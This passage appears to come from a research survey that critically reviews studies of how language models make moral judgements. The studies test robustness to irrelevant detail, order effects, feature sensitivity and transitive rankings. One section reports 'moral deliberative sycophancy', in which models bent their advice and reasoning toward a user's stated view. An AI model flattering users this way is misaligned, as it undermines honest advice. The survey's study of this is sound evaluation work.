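On the published cases, raters thought that four of the six models identified the relevant features better than the public did. On the cluttered cases, no model did better and three did worse. The differences were modest. The researchers estimated a score β for each model, where the probability that raters prefer its answer to the public's is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the lowest score on the cluttered cases, fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%. Raters also had no significant preference between any model's overall conclusions on the cluttered cases and the public's.

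We can't be sure that the irrelevant details caused even this decline, because no model saw the same case with and without them. The two experiments used different cases, and the new ones were also less likely to have appeared in the training text. The comparison also favored "the public", because for each case the researchers picked the best of several people's answers, partly for how persuasive it was, but took each model's first answer. Professional philosophers, whose answers they selected in a similar way, did no better than the public. Philosophers may be no better at this task, or the raters' preferences may be a poor measure of moral skill.

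### The same cases with and without clutter

MORPH-1K avoids the main weakness of that design by testing each case with and without added material. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 cases of about a hundred words each, covering concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from family life to public institutions. Eight models released between February and April 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each case, first on its own and then with five kinds of additions: Shaw and colleagues' pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories, irrelevant details within the case, and an unrelated earlier conversation.

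To compare the lists, the researchers used a further model to turn each feature into a vector, a long row of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. For each feature in one list, the researchers found the closest match in the other, and then averaged these best scores. The similarity between lists for the clean and cluttered versions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated cases had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, which the researchers used as a floor. Every model stayed well above its own floor with every kind of added material, and Kilov and colleagues conclude that clutter left the moral content of the lists largely intact.

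The floor is too low to support this conclusion. A similarity above it shows that a model's list for cluttered Anika is closer to its list for plain Anika than to a list for some unrelated case, which would be true of almost any list on the same subject. A better baseline would be the similarity between two lists for the same clean case, just as the self-disagreement rate is the baseline for verdicts. If that similarity were also 0.86, clutter would have made no difference, but if it were 0.95, clutter would have made a considerable difference. The researchers could have measured this because they asked about each version three times, but they merged the three lists and did not report it.

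An average can also stay high when the one feature that matters most is lost. Suppose nine of ten features have close matches at 0.88, but the tenth, on which the verdict depends, is missing from the other list, so its best match scores only 0.60. The average is (9 × 0.88 + 0.60)/10 = 0.852, which would look like success. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and added material. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content differently, but accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real moral change.

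To show that the measure can detect failure, the researchers tried it on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. In several conditions its lists scored around or below 0.61, the average floor for the eight main models, which suggests that not every model would pass. But a model this small may struggle to write a sensible list even for a clean case, so the check shows only that the measure detects gross failures. The researchers could test whether it also detects subtle ones by deleting an important feature from a good list and seeing how far the score falls.

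A model could give stable lists by answering "honesty, fairness and harm to others" every time, just as it could give stable verdicts by calling everything wrong. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. The floor does rule out a single stock answer, because the model would give it for unrelated cases too, and its floor would be as high as its score. But a model might have one stock answer for family duties and another for fraud at work. It would stay above the floor, since the unrelated cases came from different areas, and still miss whatever distinguishes one family's dispute from another's. To detect this, researchers have to change a relevant feature and see whether the answer changes.

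A model could list the relevant features well, mentioning Maya's promise and the injured cyclist every time, and still change its verdict on which matters more. MORPH-1K therefore does not contradict Shaw and colleagues' results, which concern verdicts. The models were also very different. Shaw and colleagues found the largest shifts in models with three or four billion parameters that answered at once, whereas the MORPH-1K models were mostly much larger and reasoned at length before answering.

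### The user's opinion and the order of the arguments

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested the advice that four large models gave on 200 dilemmas over which reasonable people could disagree. Half the dilemmas came from everyday life, and half were about choices that an AI agent might face. A simulated user described the dilemma, gave one consideration for an action and one against it, then asked "So what do I do?" Another model scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). The researchers varied the conversations in several ways, which produced 48,000 conversations in total.

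In some prompts, the user broke off to remark on the lovely weather. The effect was negligible, with an average difference reliably smaller than 0.2 for all four models, which is less than one step on the scoring scale. However, changes in opposite directions could cancel out in this average, and a remark about the weather is easy to ignore because it is clearly not part of the dilemma.

In others, the user said near the start whether they thought they should take the action. The advice from GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models shifted towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13, or 2 to 6.5% of the scale, though the shift in a single dilemma could be as large as 1.5. Claude Opus 4.6's advice did not shift significantly. Tennant and colleagues call the tendency to adjust both reasons and advice "moral deliberative sycophancy". They had a model flag passages that seemed designed to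 justify what the user already wanted. These were more common when the user had stated a view, and in the models whose advice shifted more.

People facing a dilemma usually know more about it than they have written down, so their belief that an act is right may be informative, even though it doesn't make the act right. Their wishes sometimes matter in themselves. One of the dilemmas concerns a couple who cannot conceive and are considering a surrogate, and it would be odd to ignore their wishes when advising them. A better test would attribute the opinion to a stranger who has read the same description as the model and has no stake in the outcome.

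The order of the two considerations had a larger effect. Reversing it switched the advice between for and against in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the considerations over two messages instead of giving both in one changed the advice in 10 to 24%. When they came in separate messages, the models tended to favour the later one. The researchers ran each version of a conversation only once, so some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. But chance would not consistently favour the later consideration, so the order must have had some effect.

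No model passed all of the tests. Tennant and colleagues compare changing a verdict for such reasons to claiming that 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. This comparison is too harsh because, unlike the order of numbers in a sum, the order in which a user raises points can carry information. People often leave their most serious worry until last, and the researchers note that a user might raise a point later to persuade the model. They also chose dilemmas that, unlike sums, have no obvious right answer, so a small change can alter the advice.

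### People are distractible too

Shaw and colleagues point to experiments in which pleasant smells in a shopping mall made people more helpful, and others in which lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Further studies linked disgusting smells to lower support for gay marriage. Situationists, who think circumstances often explain conduct better than character does, rely on such results. Their critics question the experiments or reply that real virtue is rare. The helping studies measured behaviour rather than judgement, and someone who walks past a person in need because of a noisy lawnmower may readily agree that he should have stopped.

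Even people whose judgements do shift may have moral principles. A shift shows that something besides a principle affected the verdict, but a principle may have affected it too. Particularists may doubt that people have principles, but they also have to explain such shifts, because a smell should not sway a judge who looks carefully at each case and sees what matters in it. Irrelevant influences are a failing on either view, so we cannot use them to decide which view fits a particular judge.

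The size of the influence matters more, because it determines how much regularity is left to explain. In clear cases, GPT-4.1 favoured the action that kept the rule with a probability of about 99% or more, whatever story came first. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probability after an unpleasant story was 67%, not far above the 50% it would get by choosing a letter regardless of content, so there is much less reason to think it reliably applies a principle.

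Some models shift in the same direction as people, but this is also only weak evidence that they judge in the same way. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories in the training text often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour. If so, a model that chooses badly after reading about the drunk at the station may just be continuing a familiar kind of story, as we would expect if it were pattern matching over training cases.

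People can often correct a lapse of this kind when they stop to think, and one of the models did something similar. On a set of fifty clear scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3 4B's figure by seven points when it answered immediately and by one point when it reasoned first. We would expect this if the model had learned something like a principle and sometimes failed to use it when answering quickly. But reasoning also gives a model more chance to recall how similar cases are usually judged, so a model that only matched new cases to familiar ones might show the same pattern.

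## Do verdicts change in the right way when a relevant feature changes?

Researchers can also change a feature of a case that should matter and check whether the verdict changes in the right direction. If Maya stays in bed after promising her neighbour a lift, a model should judge her more harshly than if she had promised nothing. A model whose verdicts changed with every alteration would pass this test too, so researchers still need the earlier tests, which check that rewording and irrelevant details don't change the verdict. Relevant changes should affect verdicts much more than irrelevant ones do.

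It is hard to change only one feature. Suppose the altered story says the neighbour got the promise by threatening Maya's dog. The promise no longer binds her, but the dog is in danger if she stays in bed, so she still has a reason to get up. The story also has to say that the dog is safe at her sister's house, so that it tests only the effect of the threat on the promise.

Comparing unpaired cases makes this problem much worse. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet twelve dilemmas, ranging from torturing a kidnapper to lying on a résumé. Both models favoured the best outcome in some dilemmas and kept to a rule in others. But the dilemmas differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference made the models switch.

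### Stated benefits, vivid suffering and family

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a set of paired cases called Contextual MoralChoice from the ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice. In each dilemma, one action breaks a rule such as "do not kill" and the other keeps it. For example, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three altered versions of each dilemma. One states the benefits of breaking the rule, such as that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the suffering vividly, with the hostages screaming on a recording. A third makes the hostages your family. Of the 302 dilemmas in the final set, 269 have a version with stated benefits, 138 have one with vivid suffering, and 178 have one with someone close to you.

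The researchers put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the actions. For a dilemma x and its altered version v(x), they define the shift as

p(breaks the rule | v(x)) − p(breaks the rule | x).

If a model chooses to kill the leader 20% of the time in the original scenario and 32% of the time when the hostages are your family, the shift is 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

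In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. Nearly all became more willing to break it in all three variations, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The table gives average shifts in percentage points for the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations, and for a survey of 132 people on 20 dilemmas.

| | Stated benefits | Vivid suffering | Someone close |
|---|---|---|---|
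| 15 open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

Models thus responded most to stated benefits, while people responded most to closeness. But the order for people is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (5 to 19 points for closeness and 4 to 13 for stated benefits). People in the survey were also told to follow their first intuition, which Sauter and Schirmer think may have weakened the effect of stated benefits.

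They checked whether the dilemmas that shifted people most also shifted each model most. The correlations were often weak, and for GPT-5.1 they were close to zero in all three variations. But only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so each human shift has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shifts. With so much noise, the correlations could be weak even if models and people responded the same way.

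Agreement with people would not show that a shift was right. Of the three variations, stated benefits are the most plausibly relevant, since almost any moral view counts preventing deaths in an act's favour. But the researchers meant to spell out benefits that the original already implied, and a judge who had already considered them would have no reason to shift. The hostage example, however, adds information, because the original does not mention further crimes. Some of the shift may therefore be a sensible response to new information, and some a response to emphasis.

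A moral verdict should depend on how much people suffer, but arguably not on how vividly their suffering is described. Vivid descriptions also convey facts, however, which makes their effect hard to interpret. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, adding a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the choices of some GPT-4 and Claude models. A reader could reasonably infer from those words that the user was doing more harm than the original version suggested. A test of vividness alone would need to state the severity of the harm plainly in both versions and describe it vividly in only one.

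A model that ignored closeness entirely could still be following a defensible principle, because moral theories disagree about whether closeness matters. Utilitarians count everyone's suffering equally, while common sense recognises special duties to one's family. Even if we have those duties, it is not clear that they make it more permissible to kill someone. Many people would smuggle medicine for their own child but not for a stranger, and we might excuse them without thinking that the child's illness was a better reason to smuggle than the stranger's. The models chose between actions such as "I kill the leader", and these choices don't distinguish what is permissible from what someone would understandably do.

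The design also has no irrelevant changes to serve as a baseline, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. Random guessing is unlikely to explain the shifts, because the open models broke the rule 42.8% of the time in the original dilemmas and would have had to guess about 80% of the time to raise this by 5.8 points through guessing alone. Text length cannot explain the effect of closeness either, because those versions were only about one and a half words longer on average. But the alterations all favour breaking the rule, so a model that leaned towards whichever side the text emphasised would show the same pattern. Adding benefits of keeping the rule, such as the gang's promise to release the hostages tomorrow, would test for this.

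A model's strictness about the rules in the original dilemmas did not predict how far it shifted. Newer closed models shifted less than older ones. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, shifted by 4 to 5 points in each variation, and turning on its reasoning changed the size of the shift by less than 1.5 points. Sauter and Schirmer could strengthen or weaken the shifts in one small model by altering its internal activity.

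### Means, side effects and omissions

The doctrine of double effect is a well-known candidate for a principle that people follow without being able to state. According to the doctrine, causing harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. When someone diverts the trolley onto a side track, the death of the person there is a side effect, because the five would be saved even if the side track were empty. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. His death is usually considered a means, because his body stops the trolley.

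In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models endorsed pulling the lever and one declined to choose. Six rejected pushing the man, one declined, and Gemini endorsed pushing him. The doctrine predicts this pattern, but these two cases are among the most discussed in moral philosophy, so a model could have learned the usual answers from its training text. The cases also differ in that only the footbridge case involves pushing someone by hand. If a switch dropped the man through a trapdoor instead, he would still be used as a means, but nobody would have to push him.

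Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate such features in *MoCa*, using 62 stories from four earlier papers. Two experts recorded whether the harm in each story was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent used personal force, and who benefited. They also recorded whether the agent acted on the victim or on the source of the threat. The researchers then estimated each feature's average effect on the verdicts, and found that the features affected models' verdicts quite differently from people's. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but on only 42% of the stories when verdicts were classed as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". The stories were already published, so the models may have been trained on them.

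New cases avoid this problem. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 fill in templates that varied three features: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable or would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. This gave eight versions of each scenario. They tested 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten scenarios with mild harms. People and both models rated acts as less permissible when the harm was a means, and also when it was avoidable. In people, the estimated effect of avoidability (0.24) was more than twice that of using harm as a means (0.09).

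The models therefore separated the cases in the direction that the doctrine predicts, but one example casts doubt on whether they were responding to the distinction between means and side effects. Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, which will deprive residents of it for a while and disappoint them. The story introduces this harm with the words "as a means to" improving the facilities, and the researchers classed it as a means. But the renovation would go just as well if nobody minded the closure, so under the doctrine the residents' disappointment is a side effect. A model that rated this version lower may have reacted only to the phrase. Fränken and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote the stories, so they had to generate the two kinds separately and supervise that stage. Its ratings could still have followed the distinction,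 but better examples would be needed to show this.

The models' permissibility ratings did not clearly depend on whether the agent acted or failed to act. The researchers expected people to judge acts more harshly than omissions, but the estimated effect for people was slightly in the opposite direction.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, studied this distinction with 218 pairs of mirrored cases. In one pair, your car has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if you say so, and you are asked whether you will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless you intervene, and you are asked whether you will stop the friend. Someone who cares only about what happens to the deer should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Someone who answers "no"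 to both chooses not to intervene each time, although the deer lives in the first case and dies in the second.

Across eight models, the share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a different problem, answering "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs. In three families of open models, the larger version gave two "no" answers less often than the smaller one. Llama 3.1 70B gave matching verdicts about the outcome in 84% of pairs.

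These rates overstate how often models favour inaction in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which models playing the parts of different moral philosophers disagreed. On average, models answered "no" twice in 30% of the selected cases and 12% of the excluded ones. Inaction also always corresponds to the answer "no", so the test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from the bias towards the word "no" that Huang measured. And someone who holds that killing is worse than letting die could, without contradiction, refuse to order the deer's death and see no duty to stop the friend.

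Asking models to state a relevant moral principle before answering reduced the average number of double "no" answers and made verdicts about the outcome more consistent. It also increased double "yes" answers, which are harder to defend with any familiar principle. Asking for a tentative answer and then for arguments against it made double "no" answers more common.

### When a feature counts in one case and not in another

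Most of these studies estimate one effect for each feature. Holism implies that the effect may depend on what else is true of the case, so testing it requires changing two features in every combination. Suppose we ask a language model many times whether it was permissible for Maya to stay in bed, varying whether she has promised the lift and whether the neighbour has threatened her dog, which is now safe. The table gives invented results and the predictions of two simple models of the verdicts.

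| Case | Share of "permissible" verdicts | Best fixed weights | Rule with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, no threat | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Promise, no threat | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Threat, no promise | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Promise made under threat | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Let B be 1 if staying in bed breaks a promise and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if there was a threat and 0 if not. A model with fixed weights says that

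p = a + bB + cT,

so breaking a promise must change the result by the same amount b whether or not there was a threat. In the table it lowers the share by 0.50 without a threat and by 0.02 with one. The closest fit, by least squares, is p = 0.78 − 0.26B + 0.24T, which misses every figure by 0.12 and predicts an impossible share of 1.02.

Adding an interaction, a term that applies only when both features are present, solves the problem:

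p = 0.90 − 0.50B + 0.48BT.

The results therefore refute the principle that breaking a promise always counts equally against an act. But they do not refute a principle with an exception built in, such as "breaking a promise counts against an act unless someone extorted the promise". We can write this as

p = 0.90 − 0.50B(1 − T).

It uses two numbers, one fewer than the fixed weights, and is wrong by only 0.02 in one case. Since B(1 − T) = B − BT, the exception is an interaction in which the threat exactly cancels the weight of the promise.

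Four results like these show only that the verdicts are holistic about promises, which generalists and particularists can both accept.

An interaction can also appear in the verdicts without holism, when each feature's weight is fixed. In the cyclist case, for example, the promise still counts but the rescue outweighs it. Suppose that fixed weights add up to a score z, and that the share of "permissible" verdicts is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A promise with a weight of −2.6 lowers the share from 90% to 40% when Maya stays in bed for no good reason. If saving the cyclist adds 5 to the score, the same promise lowers the share only from 99.9% to 99.0%. The promise has the same weight in both cases, but it seems to matter less in the second because the share starts so close to 100%.

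For this reason, researchers should test for interactions in the scores as well as in the percentages. The extorted promise passes this check. Without a promise, the share is 0.90 with or without a threat. Adding a promise therefore lowers the share from the same starting point in both cases, so any scale that keeps the results in order will still show a larger drop in one case than in the other.

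### Predicting verdicts on new cases

Ten features that are each present or absent can interact in 1,013 ways, 45 of them between pairs. A researcher who can add interactions freely can fit almost any set of verdicts, so the fit has to predict verdicts on cases that weren't used to make it. If a few weights and exceptions predict these well, the verdicts have the kind of order that a set of principles would produce. If every new group of cases needs its own exceptions, the particularist's description looks better.

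Researchers have taken steps towards this with people's verdicts. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) defined moral principles as fixed weights on features such as being young, old or a doctor, and applied it to the self-driving car dilemmas of the Moral Machine. The weights add up to a score for each option, and the difference between the scores determines the probability of choosing each one. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) improved a model of this kind by finding human verdicts that a neural network predicted better, then adding terms for particular types of dilemma. One such term strongly favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. With six of these terms, the simple model reached 77.1% accuracy, close to the network's. In this narrow set of dilemmas, a short list of principles that depend on the type of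 case captured nearly everything the network could find.

The largest study of language models on these dilemmas, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), estimated only the average effect of each of nine features on the choices of 52 models. An average effect can hide an interaction between features. If half of our cases about Maya involved a threat, the average effect of promise-breaking would be −0.26, which is wrong for both free and extorted promises. The study also reused Takemoto's earlier prompts, which Oh and Demberg criticised.

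*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) predicted how morally models acted in games from the type of game, the moral context, the opponent and the risk to the model's survival. It used a method that can capture interactions between these factors, and tested its predictions on held-out data. But the published analysis ranks the factors by importance and doesn't show how they combine. It also covers what models do, which may differ from how they judge.

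The closest test on moral judgements had models compare people rather than single acts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models which of two people was morally better. At first, each person was described by one act, such as returning a lost wallet. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss, as in chess. They then described each person by two acts, rated these 160 combinations in the same way, and checked whether the ratings of the separate acts predicted the ratings of the combinations.

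The sum of the two separate ratings explained 73% of the variation in the combined ratings. This is not strong evidence for fixed weights because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, any rule on which every act counts would predict well. A stricter test compares combinations with almost equal sums. Someone who had done something heroic and something slightly wrong was rated an average of 35 Elo points above someone who had done two small good deeds. By the usual Elo formula, a lead of 35 points means winning about 55% of the time. The difference is small, but it appeared in all ten models. It also appeared when the researchers predicted these combinations from a flexible curve fitted without them, so it does not depend on assuming a straight line.

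The models therefore give extra weight to extreme deeds rather than simply adding up a person's good and bad ones, and they resemble one another in this more than people resemble one another. When 25 people judged five such comparisons, they agreed with the models 62% of the time, which could be chance. This pattern differs from the holism that the extorted promise illustrates, because a heroic act may count in someone's favour every time, just by more than its separate rating suggests. A single principle for combining deeds could produce the whole pattern.

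Sauter and Schirmer's results hint at something closer to holism. Stating the benefits made models 12.7 points more willing to break a promise, but only 0.4 points more willing to cheat. Models might treat good consequences as a reason to break some rules but not others. But the benefits differed between dilemmas, and only twelve of the dilemmas with stated benefits involved promises, so the benefits of cheating may just have been smaller. Sauter and Schirmer also varied one feature at a time, so they couldn't test for interactions between features. Fränken and colleagues did vary features in combination, but their analysis of people's ratings gave each feature a single fixed effect.

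Researchers could test this directly with the extorted promise. They could estimate the exception from cases involving threats, then use it to predict verdicts on promises obtained by blackmail, by a lie about an illness, or by getting someone drunk. A model that had learned only that threats cancel promises would treat the last two as ordinary promises. A model that had learned a broader principle about consent should excuse Maya in all three cases, but still hold her to the promise if the neighbour had only been rude when he asked.

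## Do the verdicts fit together into one set of priorities?

A person can apply each moral principle sensibly and still be inconsistent about which matters more. Over many conflicts like the one between Maya's promise and the injured cyclist, a person's choices may follow one order of priorities, several, or none. Researchers have tested whether language models' choices follow such an order, using methods that economists and psychologists developed for people. Some conclude that the models behave as if they had stable values. Others conclude that the apparent order comes partly from how researchers combine the answers.

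### Why a ranking rules out cycles

If Maya judges by a stable ranking, her comparisons must be transitive. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as wrong as y". Then, for any three acts,

x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z.

If she can also compare any two of the acts, we can give each act x a number u(x) for its wrongness, so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). A cycle makes this impossible. If she judged A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

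Someone who chose between acts by tossing a coin would soon produce a cycle. With three acts, there are three pairwise comparisons and eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cyclic. With seven acts, there are 21 comparisons and 2,097,152 patterns, of which only 5,040, or 0.24%, fit a ranking without ties.

### Moral choices under a budget

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they buy. Someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that such choices not contradict one another.

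Suppose Maya gives £12 a week to charity. In the first week, a meal costs £1 and a night's shelter costs £2, and she pays for two meals and five nights. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she pays for five meals and two nights. She could have bought five meals and two nights in the first week for £9 and spent the other £3 on extra help, so she seems to prefer two meals and five nights. But in the second week she could have bought two meals and five nights for £9, and she chose five meals and two nights instead.

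The axiom forbids this contradiction and longer ones of the same kind. If a chain of choices shows that she likes x at least as much as y, she must never choose y when x would have cost less. The economist Sidney Afriat proved that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function, which gives each option a numerical score, makes every choice the highest-scoring option available.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied this test to 39 models in October 2024. The survey had five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. A model could rate its agreement with each from 0 to 5. After one unrestricted round, it faced 160 rounds in which it had to choose one of 100 ready-made sets of five ratings, all with the same total cost. In one round,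 for example, the ratings had to satisfy

2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12,

so one more point of agreement with the first statement cost two points elsewhere. Other rounds doubled the cost of a different statement, or charged for disagreement instead of agreement.

No model satisfied the axiom, so Seror measured how badly each one violated it. A model's score is the largest fraction e at which its contradictions disappear when we count only alternatives that required at most e times the budget. Maya's contradiction disappears at e = 9/12 = 0.75. The best model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.417, so its contradictions disappeared only when we excluded alternatives that required more than about 5 of the 12 points.

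The models made 160 choices to Maya's two, which left far more room for contradiction, so their low scores don't show that they were more confused than she was. Each round also offered a random sample of 100 options, which might not include the one a consistent chooser wanted. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options. Two models scored higher than at least 99% of these choosers, five more scored higher than at least 95%, and another two scored higher than at least 90%. Seror concludes that the seven models above 95% behaved "as if guided by nearly stable moral principles", but allows that their consistency may come from imitating moral talk.

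Seven of the 39 models passed at the 95% level, when only about two would have if every model had chosen at random. But five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, each did no better than at least 96% of the random choosers. The seven that passed included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed. That would be surprising if the test measured stable moral principles.

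The test may instead have picked up a habit with numbers. Seror estimated the ratings that each of the seven models would ideally give, and they all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. A model that ignored the statements and chose whichever ratings looked most moderate would have a perfectly good utility function,

u(q) = −Σ(qₛ − 2.5)²,

and would pass for that reason. In the unrestricted round, Llama 3.2 1B strongly disagreed with all five statements, although its estimated ideal ratings were close to neutral. Seror suggests that it may have censored itself when asked directly, but a preference for middling numbers would explain the difference too. Repeating the survey with the statements replaced by nonsense would help to decide between these explanations. Simulating a chooser with fixed preferences would also show how high a score the restricted options allow.

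### Which of two wrongs is worse?

*Do large language models rank moral values?*, by Katelyn Wasson and colleagues, tests transitivity more directly. The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, which they sorted into seven categories: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and offences against liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into a few basic kinds. In one set, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, and a US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

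The researchers used six sets of seven wrongs, arranged by how severe people had rated them. Five models chose the worse wrong in every pair within a set, once with the pair in each order. This gave 60 choice sets of 21 comparisons each. Like Shaw and colleagues, the researchers used probabilities instead of sampling answers. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply.

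The researchers had to decide when a group of probabilities counts as transitive, because a probability of 70% is not itself a judgement that one wrong is worse than another. They used three standards from the theory of choice.

| Choice model | What it requires | Choice sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | A single ranking, with at least a 50% chance of picking the higher-ranked wrong in every pair | 36 of 60 |
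| High certainty model | The same, with at least a 90% chance in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| General random utility model | Probabilities that a mixture of rankings could produce | 13 of 60 |

To understand the mixture, imagine a pack of cards with a complete ranking on each. Whenever the model has to compare two wrongs, it draws a card at random and follows it. If A is above B on 90% of the cards, and B is above C on 90%, then A must be above C on at least 80%, because at most 10% of the cards can break each link. In general, a mixture requires

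P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three wrongs, and further conditions apply when there are seven. A model can satisfy this standard without having a single ranking. If it picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%, its majority choices are cyclic, but a mixture of rankings could produce them. Conversely, a model that always picks A over B and B over C, but A over C only half the time, fits a single ranking under the weak standard and no mixture.

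Wasson and colleagues describe the order they found as partial and unstable, but 36 of the 60 sets fit a single ranking, far more than the 0.24% expected from random choices. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, 6 of them decisively. Nine of DeepSeek V3.2's sets fit a ranking, but none did so decisively.

The mixture standard is also stricter than it sounds. A model fails it by assigning 100% probability to A being worse than B and to B being worse than C, but only 97% to A being worse than C, because 1 + 1 − 0.97 is more than 1. Psychologists testing people must allow for sampling error. The researchers here had exact probabilities and allowed essentially no error, so even a slight effect from the order of the options could make a set fail.

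The strongest evidence against stable rankings comes from reversing that order. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the reversal changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the violations of transitivity. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in three of its six sets and DeepSeek in one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick never did. A swap between two nearly equal wrongs counts the same here as a complete reversal of the ranking, so the total doesn't show how large the changes usually were. Some were very large, as in one of Grok's sets, where physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

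A habit of choosing by position could even create a ranking. Suppose the researchers always present the pairs in the order of a fixed list, for example with physical harm before loyalty and loyalty before sanctity. A model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list as a perfectly transitive ranking, and swapping the order within each pair will reverse that ranking. Grok's set came close to this, since the three wrongs at the bottom of one ranking were the three at the top of the other. Some of the 36 successes may therefore reflect position more than any view about the wrongs.

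Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings that appeared, and offences against authority and loyalty filled the bottom two places in 20. This pattern could reflect a priority for preventing physical harm, or it could reflect severity alone, since people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts in every set. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing acts of similar severity from different sets. For example, people rated a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler 2.7 for severity and the ambassador's joke 2.8. If a model condemned the physical harm more strongly in many such pairs, its rankings would depend on the kind of wrong as well as severity.

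A drawback of reading the first token is that the model must answer before it has reasoned, and the researchers ran all five models with reasoning switched off. They also had to leave out Claude models because Anthropic does not make first-token probabilities available. The results therefore apply to quick judgements, and the same models might give more orderly answers after reasoning.

### Averages that create a ranking

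Researchers often average a model's answers before looking for a pattern, which can produce a ranking that was in none of the original sets of answers. In the following example, each figure is the chance that a model judges the first wrong to be worse than the second.

| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

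In set 1, the model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. In set 2, it usually makes the opposite choice in each pair, which reverses the cycle. The averages across the two sets rank A first, B second and C third, and they fit a mixture of rankings even though neither set does.

Wasson and colleagues found the same effect in their data. When they averaged each model's 12 choice sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four models put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did. Anyone who saw only the averages would think these models shared a stable and fairly human set of priorities.

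Part of the explanation is that averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle, where the mixture standard is easy to meet. With three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds meet it. If each set of probabilities fits a mixture, their average always does too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. But if each set fits a single ranking, their average may not, just as voters with consistent opinions can produce a cyclic majority.

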